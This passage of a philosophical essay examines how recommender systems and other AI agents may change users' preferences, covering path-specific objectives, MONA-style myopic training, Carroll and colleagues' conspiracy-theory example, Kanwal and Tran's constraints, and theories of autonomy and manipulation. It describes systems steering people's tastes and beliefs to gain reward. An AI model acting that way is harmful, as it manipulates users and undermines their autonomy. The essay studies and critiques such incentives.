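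The simulation shows that the calculation is feasible and affects drift in the expected direction. It can't show how much would change on a real platform, because the researchers wrote the rule for how tastes respond to articles. They also had no second tally like the one for barging, since they did not claim to know which changes in preferences would be good.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

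To use the method, a platform has to work out U(π, a, Z(ā)). Showing different feeds to randomly chosen users can work for this if only the next step counts, but it generally doesn't work over several steps.

Suppose this week's feed affects whether Piet watches late at night next week. Watching late adds clicks directly, which the objective should count. It also lets clips sink in and so changes his taste, and the objective should ignore the clicks that result from that change. To calculate the score, we need to know whether he watches late under the actual feed, to count the direct clicks, and whether he would have watched late under the default feed, to work out his taste. We can't observe both, because Piet gets only one feed in a given week.

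In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call a variable in this position a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another. They prove that if the graph contains a recanting witness, no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments can determine it, provided that no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

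Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which in their graph can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. We might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without it. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

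The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment. Suppose the platform has three equally common types of user, and two thirds of users watch late under the old feed and one third under the new one. The new feed could change everyone, with one type starting to watch late and the other two stopping. Or it could change only one type, who stop, while another type always watches late and the third never does. Both cases give the same fractions in every experiment, because nobody can observe what the same person would do under both feeds. But a score that depends on the combination of each person's responses to the two feeds can differ between the two cases.

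Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reverse the condition in this theorem when they write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is "no node" of the troublesome kind. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states it correctly, as do Avin and colleagues. The 2022 paper's conclusion that experiments are not enough is still correct, because beyond one step the graph for the method does contain such a node. The rest of the environment affects utility both directly and through later preferences.

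There are ways around the problem, but each has a limitation. Avin and colleagues note that experiments can determine the effect even with a recanting witness if all the relationships are linear, but relationships involving people's tastes are unlikely to be. In a simulation, an engineer can run the same user through both feeds with the same random events, which is why Farquhar and colleagues could calculate their scores. A platform could do this too, but the scores would be only as good as its model of how its users change.

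Statisticians who face the same problem in medicine add assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), for example, assumes that certain variables are independent across the two imagined worlds. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody observes both worlds. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. A more modest option is to calculate a range instead of a single figure, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) does for the share of people whom a treatment harms along a particular path. A platform could use such a range to rule out its worst feeds, but it would still have to decide how much harm is too much, which that paper treats as a normative choice.

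Another way to avoid the estimate is to stop rewarding the agent for later outcomes. *MONA* (2025) uses the same graphical test to analyse a method of this kind, in which the agent optimises one step at a time and an overseer's approval stands in for longer-term consequences. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state, whereas the MONA agent has one only on the current state and on its reward and approval for that step. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing from changing a user's tastes if the change increased its reward only in later steps. But it might still gain from changing her mood before she clicks. Ward and colleagues point out that this incentive exists even in a single step, because people usually read a post before deciding whether to "like" it.

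### A test of the influencer

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in their way can be seen as not intending to affect the delicate state. Ward and colleagues apply this to manipulation. If manipulation is intentional and covert influence, a system that doesn't intend to influence a user's preferences isn't manipulating her, even if her preferences change.

An incentive differs from an intention, however. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. Incentives are therefore easier to establish, since an engineer can work them out from the objective and the graph without first deciding what it means for a program to have a goal. Researchers still disagree about what it means, and *Goal-Directedness is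 in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes some who attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, and others who look for goals in measurable states inside it.

But the result holds only for agents that are optimal for the objective the engineer specified. If training gives a system a different goal, the system might steer people's preferences even though that objective gives it no incentive to.

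Telling a system about an incentive is different from training it with one. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared leading language models in several simulated tasks and found that restating in the prompt an objective the model already had made almost no difference to manipulation. The paper warns against concluding that incentives in general don't shape behaviour, and a path-specific objective changes the score the system is trained on, not its prompt. Nobody seems to have published a trial of path-specific objectives with real users.

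The method judges influence by the influencer's reasons, as manipulator-focused views in the free will debate do, and it has a similar weakness. Just as those views offer little help in judging Natalie, whose values changed in a storm, the method offers little help with tastes that change as a side effect. Suppose Piet's platform had adopted it in January. When he pauses at a clip of a bee, the system shows him another because that suits his current taste. The second clip makes him like bees slightly more, and the system bases its next choice on that stronger taste. The system has no incentive to make him like bees, but by May he may like them just as much as he does in the original story. Farquhar and colleagues mention a worse case, in which the content that most interests a user, given what she already thinks, also happens to radicalise her. Ward and colleagues accept that path-specific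 objectives don't help with echo chambers.

The platform could slow this process by keeping a fixed baseline and scoring by the tastes Piet had in January, but then it would also ignore a love of bees he had picked up from a neighbour. If it updates the baseline instead, it accepts whatever tastes it finds, and would serve Piet bee clips even if a rival company had caused his enthusiasm. The barging agent likewise takes the short way whoever pushed the person into the river.

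The method can't distinguish Ruth from Piet either. They use the same platform, and if clicks are the goal, the same causal path runs from feed to taste to clicks for both. The system therefore has the same possible incentive to change their tastes, although Ruth's taste came through her own reasoning and Piet's didn't. A path-specific objective that treats taste as delicate removes the reward for changing it in both cases, whether the system uses a good argument or a hundred clips.

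Some instrumental control incentives are desirable. A tutoring program scored on its pupils' exam marks has one on their understanding, because its lessons affect the marks through what the pupils understand. Parents would not want that incentive removed. Farquhar and colleagues can say that understanding is not delicate, because it is easier to say what we want for it. That seems right, but it means that someone must make the decisive judgement, about which parts of a person's mind are delicate, before applying the method. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a complicated ethical decision.

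Some engineers build systems to change users' preferences, which this method is meant to prevent. *ProRL* (2026) describes a recommender that starts from a user's history and an item the platform has chosen, which she hasn't yet engaged with. It plans a series of intermediate items that she is likely to accept and that gradually shift her preferences towards the chosen item. Designers of such a system who adopted a path-specific objective would have to give up much of what they set out to build. The user's new taste could still be her own if she had asked for the change.

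Another approach is to distinguish between kinds of influence. Yang and Yeung (2026) do this in *Resist and Update* for the opposite problem, in which a user pushes a language model into reporting something it doesn't believe. They use the model's report in a neutral context as a baseline, and aim for reports that respond to evidence but not to pressure. In their tests, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending only on how reliable the user is said to be. A recommender held to a similar standard could get credit for changing Piet's mind with a good argument about honey, but none for wearing him down. Its designers would then need to test how the system changed his mind, as well as what it stood to gain.

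## Tests of the changed preference in a causal graph

Judging how a system changed someone's mind requires deciding which facts about the change to use. A state test uses only the person's current preference and how it fits with the rest of their mind. A distance test compares the preference with a baseline, such as the person's earlier preference or the one they would have had without the system. A route test uses the causal path by which the system influenced the preference.

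State tests are the most familiar, since Frankfurt's theory supplies one. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies it to recommender systems and calls it volitional alignment. A person is authentic, in one sense, when she acts on desires that she wholeheartedly endorses. Brown's example is a frustrated lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and deep down wants to paint. She fails the test because she doesn't endorse her wish to practise law. By this criterion alone, her parents' influence makes no difference. Piet passes the test, since he is glad of his taste.

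Brown argues that today's recommender systems work against people's second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that carries little information about those desires. The article quotes a simplified ranking formula that adds the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a share to the expected viewing time, and subtracts points for things like clickbait. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the user wants to want what she watches. So although a state test needs the fewest facts, platforms don't usually collect all of them.

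### What the final state leaves out

A state test gives the verdict f(Z), where Z describes a user's preferences at the end. If Ruth and Piet end with the same Z, they get the same verdict under any rule f. Adding more facts about the present to Z doesn't change this if the two also match in those facts. A structural theorist will welcome this result, but someone who holds a historical view can't rely on a state test.

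A historical test needs either the trajectory (the whole sequence of states and actions) or extra variables that record the relevant part of it. In a formal model, redefining the state can easily hide this requirement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that any way of scoring whole trajectories is equivalent to an ordinary reward on states if each state includes the full history so far. The new reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the whole trajectory.

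A designer could present a historical test as a test of the final state by defining that state to include the past. But such a state is not an internal condition in Mele's sense, because internal conditions exclude how the person came to be as she is. When a technical paper makes a criterion depend on the "state", the reader has to check whether that state includes the past before deciding whether the criterion is structural.

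*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of models that represent what people value as a list of preferences. Such models record what someone chose but not why, so they usually lack the details that would justify some changes of preference and not others. As a result, they tend to treat every change as equally valid.

### Three users who end up alike

A small numerical example shows how the tests come apart. It is an invention for the purpose of illustration, and none of its numbers come from data. It splits the feed in the beekeepers' graph into two variables, each running from 0 to 1: E, how many reasons for and against beekeeping the system shows, and X, how much bare exposure to bees it provides. D is how much the user deliberates, and Z is how much she likes bees. The equations are:

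D = E

Z = 0.3 + 0.4D + 0.4X

A user endorses the taste if Z is at least 0.6. Z starts at 0.3 for everyone and would stay there without reasons or exposure. Ruth gets only reasons and Piet gets only exposure. A third user, Lena, gets half as many reasons as Ruth and half as much exposure as Piet.

| | Ruth | Piet | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown (E) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bare exposure (X) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
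| Liking for bees at the end (Z) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| State test: does the user endorse the taste? | yes | yes | yes |
| Distance test: change from 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Route test: effect that avoids deliberation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent's credit if designers exclude all influence on Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's credit if designers exclude only exposure | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The state test and the distance test give all three users the same result. The distance test does use some history, since it can distinguish Piet from a woman who has loved bees since childhood and whose liking has not changed. It can't distinguish him from Ruth, but the route test can. For the route test, we set X to zero, leave the user's deliberation as it was, and measure how far Z falls. Ruth's liking doesn't fall at all, and Piet's drops back to 0.3.

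Lena is harder to judge. If either the exposure or the reasons were removed and the other kept, her liking would be 0.5 and she would not endorse the taste. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the taste to her reasoning alone or to the clips alone. A bypassing theorist has to say how large the effect that bypasses deliberation can be before the taste stops being her own, and that limit cannot be read off the equations.

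The difference also affects how one might train the system. Suppose a beekeepers' association runs it and sets its reward equal to Z. With ordinary training, the system gains 0.4 from each of the three feeds, so it has no incentive to choose one over another. A path-specific objective that treats the whole preference as delicate sets Z to 0.3 whatever the system does, so the system gains nothing from any feed, including Ruth's. If the designers exclude only the path from exposure, the system gains most by giving everyone reasons and no bare exposure.

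That may sound like what the designers want, but the system still gains by making Ruth like bees. It would do better with a misleading argument that persuades her than with a sound one that doesn't, since both kinds of argument act on her taste through deliberation.

The effects in the table add up because the equation for Z adds each influence separately. Suppose exposure also makes people more receptive to arguments, which adds a term of 0.2 times D times X. Lena now ends at 0.75. Removing either the exposure or the reasons alone lowers her liking by 0.25. These two effects add up to 0.5, although her liking rose by only 0.45. The extra 0.05 depends on both influences together, and a designer who wants to exclude exposure has to decide whether to exclude this part too.

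Measurement is also harder than the example suggests, because in the example E and X can be changed separately. A real clip of a woman lifting a frame of honey gives the viewer some reason to like beekeeping and also makes bees more familiar, and a platform can't easily reduce one effect without reducing the other.

### Changing preferences as changing rewards

In the worked example a user's taste changes, but the standard for endorsing it stays at 0.6. Carroll and colleagues study systems that act repeatedly on a person whose standards may also change. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of a program that acts step by step. At each step the program chooses an action, receives a reward and moves from one state to another, and one fixed rule assigns all the rewards. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions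 and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each value of θ has its own rule for rewards, and the program's actions can change θ. The person can therefore give an event a low score now and a high score after θ changes.

In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob gives a score of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown them. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives a score of 100 to seeing more of them. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, as a recommender trained for long-term engagement roughly does. Over two steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 20 and converting him gives 0 (−100, then 100). Over three steps, leaving him alone gives 30 and converting him gives 100. A system that plans three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

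Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which one action permanently changes the person's preferences. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average without it. Planning less far ahead is not a complete remedy, because clickbait can earn reward within a single step, and only a system that plans further ahead takes account of the trust it later loses.

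Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Five score each step by a particular set of preferences: those the person has at that step (with or without planning ahead), those she had at the start, those she has at the end, or a set that the designers have picked as correct. Two use a baseline: how her preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. One scores each step by the baseline preferences, and they class the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues as similar to it. The other forbids any policy that would make her preferences develop differently from the baseline.

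The eighth, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would score it at least as high as doing nothing. It then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy can beat in one version's scoring without scoring lower with another version. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to leave him alone.

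All eight have faults. Scoring by the final preferences makes it worthwhile to convert Bob even if the system has only one step to act. Scoring by the initial preferences protects Bob as he is now, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one and to change him back if he recovers.

The eight formulas take account of how an influence works only where the person's scores happen to reflect it. An example that Carroll and colleagues call implausible shows this most clearly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one fewer than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie scores this at least as high as doing nothing, so ParetoUD recommends it. Carroll and colleagues mark the recommendation as hard to assess. A route test would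 at least identify the troubling part, that the system frightened him into drinking more.

A second example shows how much the choice of variables matters. A tired woman is scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's, so a general objective has to treat the two alike, though many people would object only to what happens to Bob. They conclude that the right verdict may not follow from the formal structure alone. They consider the reply that the model has left out something relevant, and answer that including everything relevant will be very difficult in practice.

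Their answer is fair, but deliberation is the wrong variable for separating these two cases. The conspiracy theories give Bob plenty to think about, most of it false, while the nudge gives the woman nothing to think about. A test that rules out only influences that avoid deliberation would therefore rule out the nudge and allow the conspiracy theories. A variable for the accuracy of a person's beliefs works better here, because Bob's beliefs become less accurate and the woman's don't.

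### The constraints in "Constructive Alignment"

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and propose limits on how a system may change people, one of which concerns false beliefs. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes its test. Doing nothing does always meet the requirement to do at least as well as inaction, but ParetoUD doesn't always recommend it, as Charlie's case shows. The objection is strongest for people like Bob, whose possible selves disagree sharply.

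In Kanwal and Tran's proposal, a person has a preference state θ(t) and a belief state b(t) at each time t. The preference state has layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and general values. The system tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, and may choose only policies that respect certain limits. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, although they come mostly from the designers, and Ashton and Franklin used that word for what a user herself thinks about her preferences. The proposal is a theoretical sketch that reports no experiment and deliberately leaves open how to measure most of the quantities.

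Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D(θ(t), s(t)) ≤ ε

Here s(t) is the person's situation at time t, including her beliefs. D is how much the layers conflict over what to do in that situation, γ is a discount that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the total conflict that the designers tolerate. For example, if each layer is a set of probabilities for what she will do, D can measure the difference between the sets. This is a state test that the system has to pass repeatedly, with the results added up. It would count against a feed that keeps someone scrolling when she wants to be a person who reads.

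The formula would not penalize what the psychologists did to Sally. They replaced everything that conflicted with her new values, so the layers agreed both when she went to bed and when she woke up. But when she was a teenager trying to become less cruel, she was in conflict with herself for years, and all of that adds to the total. Ruth may also score worse than Piet, because she changed her mind twice and he never doubted. The formula penalizes conflict even when it does a person good or when the system did not cause it.

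Reflective endorsement concerns how the person judges the whole course of events afterwards:

D(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε

The symbol τ stands for the trajectory, and θ(T) for her preferences at the end. This D is large if, by those final preferences, she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. Since τ appears in the formula, two people with the same final preferences can get different verdicts, so this is not a pure state test. It resembles Christman's test and has the same weakness, which is that Sally ends up judging what the psychologists did by her implanted values.

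Kanwal and Tran recognise that the result depends on when one asks, and mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would help Sally only if the period began before the change, so that her earlier views counted. Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, and this formula has no such requirement.

Bounded influence is a distance test. It compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

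gap(t) = d(expected θ(t) under π, expected θ(t) under π₀)

Σ gap(t) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ for every t

The function d measures how far apart two preference states are, B limits its total, and δ limits its value at each moment. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but in the formula it limits how far they are from the baseline at time t, not how much they have changed since the previous step.

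Suppose Piet's liking rises by 0.1 a month for four months, while another user's rises by 0.4 in the first month and stays there. Both reach a gap of 0.4, so any δ that stops one also stops the other. A limit on speed would have to cap how much the gap grows each month, which is at most 0.1 for Piet and 0.4 for the other user.

They do differ under the budget B. Piet's gaps add up to 1.0 over the four months and the other user's to 1.6. But this is because the second change has lasted longer, and each month of a change uses up more of the budget. If Piet still likes bees in the fifth month, his total rises to 1.4, although nothing further has happened to him. Over a long enough period, any lasting change exceeds the budget unless the baseline catches up with it.

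Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose a policy moves half of its users from 0.5 to 0.9 on some political question and the other half from 0.5 to 0.1. The average preference is still 0.5, so the gap is zero, although every user's preference has changed a great deal. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by defining influence as any difference in the probabilities of the paths a person's preferences might take, not only a difference in the average.

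Epistemic integrity is the closest of the four to a route test:

expected error in b(t+1) ≤ error in b(t)

The limit applies to each belief that influences the person's preferences, and it covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that correcting students' mistaken folk theories about education changed what the students preferred. In effect, the limit rules out changing what someone wants by making her beliefs less accurate. It therefore rules out the conspiracy theories shown to Bob, but not Piet's clips, which needn't have taught him anything false.

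They also suggest that a system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, but give no formula for this.

So none of the four separates Ruth from Piet in the way a bypassing theorist would. Someone could add a limit that does, such as a requirement that the effect of exposure on Z, with deliberation held as it was, stay below 0.1. In the worked example, Ruth's feed would meet this limit and the other two feeds would not. Kanwal and Tran's model already has separate variables for what the program does and how the designers have arranged the interface. But that distinction concerns who is responsible for an influence, and Piet would have had as little to think about whichever of the two had caused the clips to appear.

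Carroll and colleagues also suggest that it may be useful to let a person's reward rule assign scores to changes from one rule to another, which would leave more to the user. If the score could also depend on how the system brought about the change, Piet in January might give a low score to acquiring a taste through repetition and a high score to acquiring it through argument. This route test would use the standards the person held before the system changed them.

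### Mele's condition as a graph

Philosophers' conditions can go into a graph too. Mele's condition for people like Sally is a good candidate because he states it so exactly. Let V(t) be a person's system of values at time t, let m be the time of the manipulation, and let A be the act. The clauses then translate as follows:

1. Her old values ruled out even a desire to do A. This needs V(t) for the years before m, and also an equation that connects values and circumstances with desires. To check the clause, one sets the circumstances by hand to whatever she might ordinarily have met with, and sees whether a desire to do A ever appears.
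2. She was responsible for having those values. Arrows from her earlier acts to V(t) can show that she helped to shape them, and Mele assumes that responsibility for one's values comes at least mainly from past actions. But an arrow doesn't show that she was responsible for those acts.
3. Recent manipulation without her consent changed her values suddenly and radically, so that A now attracts her. The graph can hold the time m, whether she consented before m, and the size and speed of the change in V(t). The designer has to supply cut-offs for "recent", "suddenly" and "radically".
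4. She can refrain only because of the implanted values, or can't refrain at all. To test this, one deletes the implanted values from the model and sees whether she could still hold back. One then restores them and sees whether any consideration open to her would stop her.

Most of this requires recording events and choosing thresholds. Clause 2 also requires a judgment about responsibility, which is what the condition should help us make. We can't make that judgment by applying the condition to her earlier acts, because she may not have been responsible for an act even if it doesn't meet the condition. Clause 3 requires a smaller judgment of this kind, since she must not be responsible for the manipulation. This is clear if none of her own choices led to it, but somebody has to judge if, for example, she volunteered for an experiment and ignored a warning.

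Surprisingly, the translation needs no variable for deliberation. Mele's general account is about bypassing, but the condition itself mentions only manipulation. Whoever draws the graph therefore needs the idea of bypassing, or something like it, to decide which arrows into V(t) count as manipulation.

The words "suddenly and radically" also don't cover slow drift, such as that of the gentle man whom many slight influences make ruthless. Suppose that manipulators reduce his aversion to violence from 0.95 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is sudden on any reading if they make it overnight, but at 0.0025 a day it takes 360 days, and his aversion never falls by more than about 0.08 in a month.

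One could repair this by adding up, over the whole year, the part of the change that bypassed his deliberation. The total would be 0.9 at either speed if he had no chance to assess the change. Unlike Kanwal and Tran's budget, it wouldn't include changes that a person reasoned his way into, but it would still include the ordinary effects of aging and the company he keeps. A fuller graph would also need variables for whether he had a fair opportunity to review the change and whether he took it.

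### The general graph and the single case

A causal graph describes a kind of situation, but judging someone's taste means judging one actual change. In the worked example, the arrow from exposure to liking applies to all three users, including Ruth, who had no bare exposure. It means that exposure would have affected her, not that it did. It would be a mistake to object to Ruth's taste because the platform's graph contains a path that avoids deliberation, since that path played no part in forming her taste.

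The formal work on incentives contains both levels. The graphical test for an incentive that Farquhar and colleagues use depends only on which arrows exist, so it covers every system with that graph. But they define a path-specific effect for one setting of the background variables, which stand for all the unmodelled factors that make one person respond differently from another. For Piet, these would include how readily he comes to like what he sees often. Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence lies between the two levels, because it concerns expected preferences under a policy. A policy may respect that limit and still change Piet far more than it changes most people.

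For a single case, we also have to be careful about what we hold fixed. Suppose Piet's neighbour keeps bees and would have talked him through the arguments in April if Piet hadn't already been an enthusiast. Without the clips, Piet would have reasoned his way to the same liking of 0.7. So if we remove the clips and let everything else take its course, his liking in May is still 0.7, and the clips seem to have had no effect. If we remove the clips but hold his deliberation at its actual level of zero, his liking falls to 0.3. The second comparison is the right one for judging the taste Piet actually has, because he never heard the neighbour's arguments.

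Evidence about groups often leaves uncertain what caused one person's preference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform shows bee clips to 100 randomly chosen users and not to 100 others, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Afterwards, 30 people in the first group like bees, compared with 10 in the second. About 10 people in the first group would therefore have liked bees without the clips, so the clips made the difference for at least 20 of the 30 who now like them. The clips may have made the difference for all 30, if they put off the 10 who would otherwise have liked bees. If Piet is one of the 30 and we know nothing else about him, the probability that he likes bees because of the clips is between two thirds and one. Even if we knew that the clips changed his preference, we would not know whether he had thought about them.

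A platform's logs can narrow this down, since they record what it showed Piet and when. But they contain very little about what he was thinking as he watched, which is the variable that separates him from Ruth. Asking him in May won't help much, because by then he gives the same reasons she does. The platform would have had to ask him along the way, but Kanwal and Tran stress that asking people about their preferences also helps form them. A question in February about why he was watching so many bees might have been the first thing to make him think about it.

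## Where the history starts: first values and the choice of baseline

Even a complete record of what Piet watched and thought since January would leave out what shaped him before then. He already had likes and dislikes, which his parents, his school and the shops in his town had influenced. A historical theorist therefore has to say how far back to look, and an engineer who measures changes in taste has to choose a baseline.

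### The regress

Ruth's love of bees seems to be her own because she weighed the arguments against what she wanted from her free time. If a hypnotist had given her those wants, her weighing would count for much less. This suggests two premises:

1. An attitude is autonomous only if the person formed it on the basis of attitudes that were already autonomous.
2. Everyone has some first attitudes, which she did not form on the basis of any earlier ones.

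It follows that nobody's first attitudes are autonomous. The attitudes a person forms next rest on those first ones, so they aren't autonomous either. The same is true of all later attitudes, including Ruth's about her bees.

Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, makes a similar point against Mikhail Valdman, who thinks a person acts autonomously only if she has deliberated about whether the desires that move her are worth keeping. But deliberating is also an action, so to be autonomous it would need an earlier deliberation, and so on. Nobody lives long enough to complete this series. Taylor doubts that even an infinitely long life would help, since there would still be no good reason to stop at any particular deliberation.

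Mele discusses a version of the first premise for responsibility, which he calls G. According to G, someone is not responsible for an act if she is not responsible for any part of the internal condition that led to it. Newborn babies aren't responsible for anything, so if G is true, no child ever becomes responsible. Mele points out that if real children do become responsible, G is false. He thinks a weaker principle, G*, might be true. Under G*, such a person lacks only full-blown responsibility for the act.

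G* doesn't lead to a regress. A child could be slightly responsible for helping a playmate find his shoes. That act could help form her character, which would make her partly responsible for the character behind her next act. But G* doesn't settle whether it matters where her starting values came from.

### Children's first values

To consider this question, Mele imagines two small boys. Mickey is a very nice child who does something kind for a playmate, and this is arguably the first act for which he has any responsibility. Mike does the same thing, but until last night he was a little rascal. While he slept, manipulators replaced his values with ones that match Mickey's.

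Mele's condition for people like Sally doesn't cover Mike, a child who had no long-standing values and wasn't responsible for the ones he had. Mele is still strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible, because his kindness came from implanted values very unlike those he lost, and without the manipulators he would have had no chance of being kind that morning. Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, disagrees about such children. He thinks it is "just dumb luck" which values a child starts with, so how the child acquired them doesn't affect whether he is slightly responsible when he first acts on them.

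Mele replies by reversing the story. If the manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully did something unkind the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey had presumably learned from the consequences of his behaviour and changed some of it, so he had some control over his values, but too little to be responsible for them.

Cyr denies that this kind of control matters. He argues in a footnote to his paper on luck that if someone is not responsible for a change in her character, her luck is the same whether the change came from her own past acts, someone else's, or nobody's. A puppy also learns from what happens when it chews shoes, and we don't conclude that it has values of its own. Still, Mickey's learning used abilities that he will later need to assess his values, which is some reason to think the manipulators took away something that was becoming his.

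In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, McKenna argues for combining Mele's requirement for developed agents with a nonhistorical theory for those who are still starting out, such as toddlers. Under this second theory, which he calls Little Agent Internalism, how small children acquire their first values doesn't matter, but the content of those values does, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

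This stops the regress immediately, but the restriction on content fits responsibility better than autonomy. Mele gives the example of a child who might be impaired by values that prevent him from grasping moral reasons. Such a child may be a poor target for blame, but it doesn't follow that his values are less his own than a kind child's.

Haji and his co-author Stefaan Cuypers instead judge early influences by their effect on the adult the child becomes. Taylor explains that they distinguish a child's initial evaluative scheme from the evolved scheme of a mature person. An evaluative scheme includes a person's standards for assessing reasons, her long-term goals, her principles for making decisions, and her motivation to act on all of these. Once her scheme has evolved, an influence on it is acceptable only if it results from the scheme or she approves of it after deliberating with the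 scheme. A small child can't give that kind of approval, so an influence on her is acceptable to the extent that it helps her become a psychologically healthy and autonomous adult.

Adults may not be able to influence a child in this way at all. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, calls this difficulty the paradox of educating for autonomy. Adults have to train small children by habit, because reasons have little effect on them, and adults also have to pass on ideas that are not the children's own. The philosopher of education Richard Peters held that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

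Peters answered that a habit can be intelligent. Someone whom adults drilled to take off his shoes at the door has an intelligent habit if he also sees that it keeps the floor clean. Abdullayeva objects that even intelligent habits promote autonomy only if they are authentic, that is, the person's own. Her solution is also forward-looking and uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future.

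Judging an upbringing by its results has a drawback too. To know which influences are acceptable, we first need to know what an autonomous adult is, and it would be circular to define her just as someone whose upbringing was acceptable. Haji and Cuypers need an independent description, such as someone who can examine and revise her own values.

Mike's manipulators may also pass this test. If his new character makes him more likely to grow up healthy and self-critical, changing him overnight seems acceptable. Haji and Cuypers could rule this out by also restricting the means, but then the results alone would no longer determine whether the change was acceptable.

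### Luck in one's character

Cyr doubts that a historical theorist can excuse manipulated adults while holding children responsible. His argument concerns constitutive luck, Thomas Nagel's term for luck in being the kind of person one is. Everyone who is responsible for anything performed a first responsible act, which came from a character she had exercised no control over. If compatibilists accept that she was responsible for that act, Cyr thinks they must also accept that Beth can be responsible for working late, because Beth had no control over her character either.

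A child's acts may not be very serious, and her abilities may differ from Beth's, so Cyr compares two children who are alike in both respects. Little Tony is kind to his sister, and this is the first act he is responsible for. Little Anton is exactly like Tony and does the same thing, but someone manipulated him a moment earlier into having Tony's values. Cyr sees no basis for holding Tony responsible but not Anton.

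The other obvious objection is that Beth lost a character she had helped to form. Cyr replies that she could presumably act responsibly at some later time, and that it would be odd to require more of her at that point than of a child acting responsibly for the first time. But Beth's new values, unlike a child's first ones, replaced opposing values she had spent years refining, so it doesn't seem odd to require her to come to terms with the change first.

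To support his view that luck reduces responsibility without removing it, Cyr compares Tony with little Anthony, who does the same kind deed but has previously endorsed the value he places on his friendship with his sibling. Anthony is more responsible than Tony because his character is less a matter of luck. Beth, like Tony, is only slightly responsible. On this view Sally would also be slightly responsible for killing George, which many people will find hard to accept.

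If we apply the same idea to autonomy, a person's first values are only slightly her own, and they become more so as she endorses them. But Anthony endorsed his value from the standpoint of his other values at the time, and at first those were also a matter of luck. If endorsement can reduce luck even when it rests on values a person has by luck, we need to know why. Cyr leaves open exactly how a person's history affects her degree of responsibility.

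The philosopher Sarah Buss avoids the regress by denying that a person has to do anything to make her attitudes her own. As Taylor presents her account, someone acts autonomously unless the decisive influence on her intentions is a cause or symptom of human malfunctioning. When manipulators replace a person's values, she malfunctions at first because she has no stable character to act from. Once she forms a new one, which may not take long, she governs herself again. So if the psychologists had left Chuck's values in Sally for a few months, she might well have become as autonomous as Chuck.

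### Wants that fit a narrow set of options

The harmful pasts so far have mostly involved manipulators, but adaptive preferences suggest that ordinary upbringings may be harmful too. A person has adaptive preferences when her wants have adjusted to what she can get. The term comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was concerned with adjustment that happens without the person noticing, which he distinguished from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible.

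Suppose Elena grew up in a town where girls left school at fourteen to keep house. She wants to keep house, is glad she wants to, and can't picture herself doing anything else. Nobody overwrote her values, because she never had contrary ones. She passes Frankfurt's test, and Mele's condition doesn't apply to her. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences like hers at face value. These scholars argue that power relations between sexes and races shape what people want in areas such as work, care, risk and obedience.

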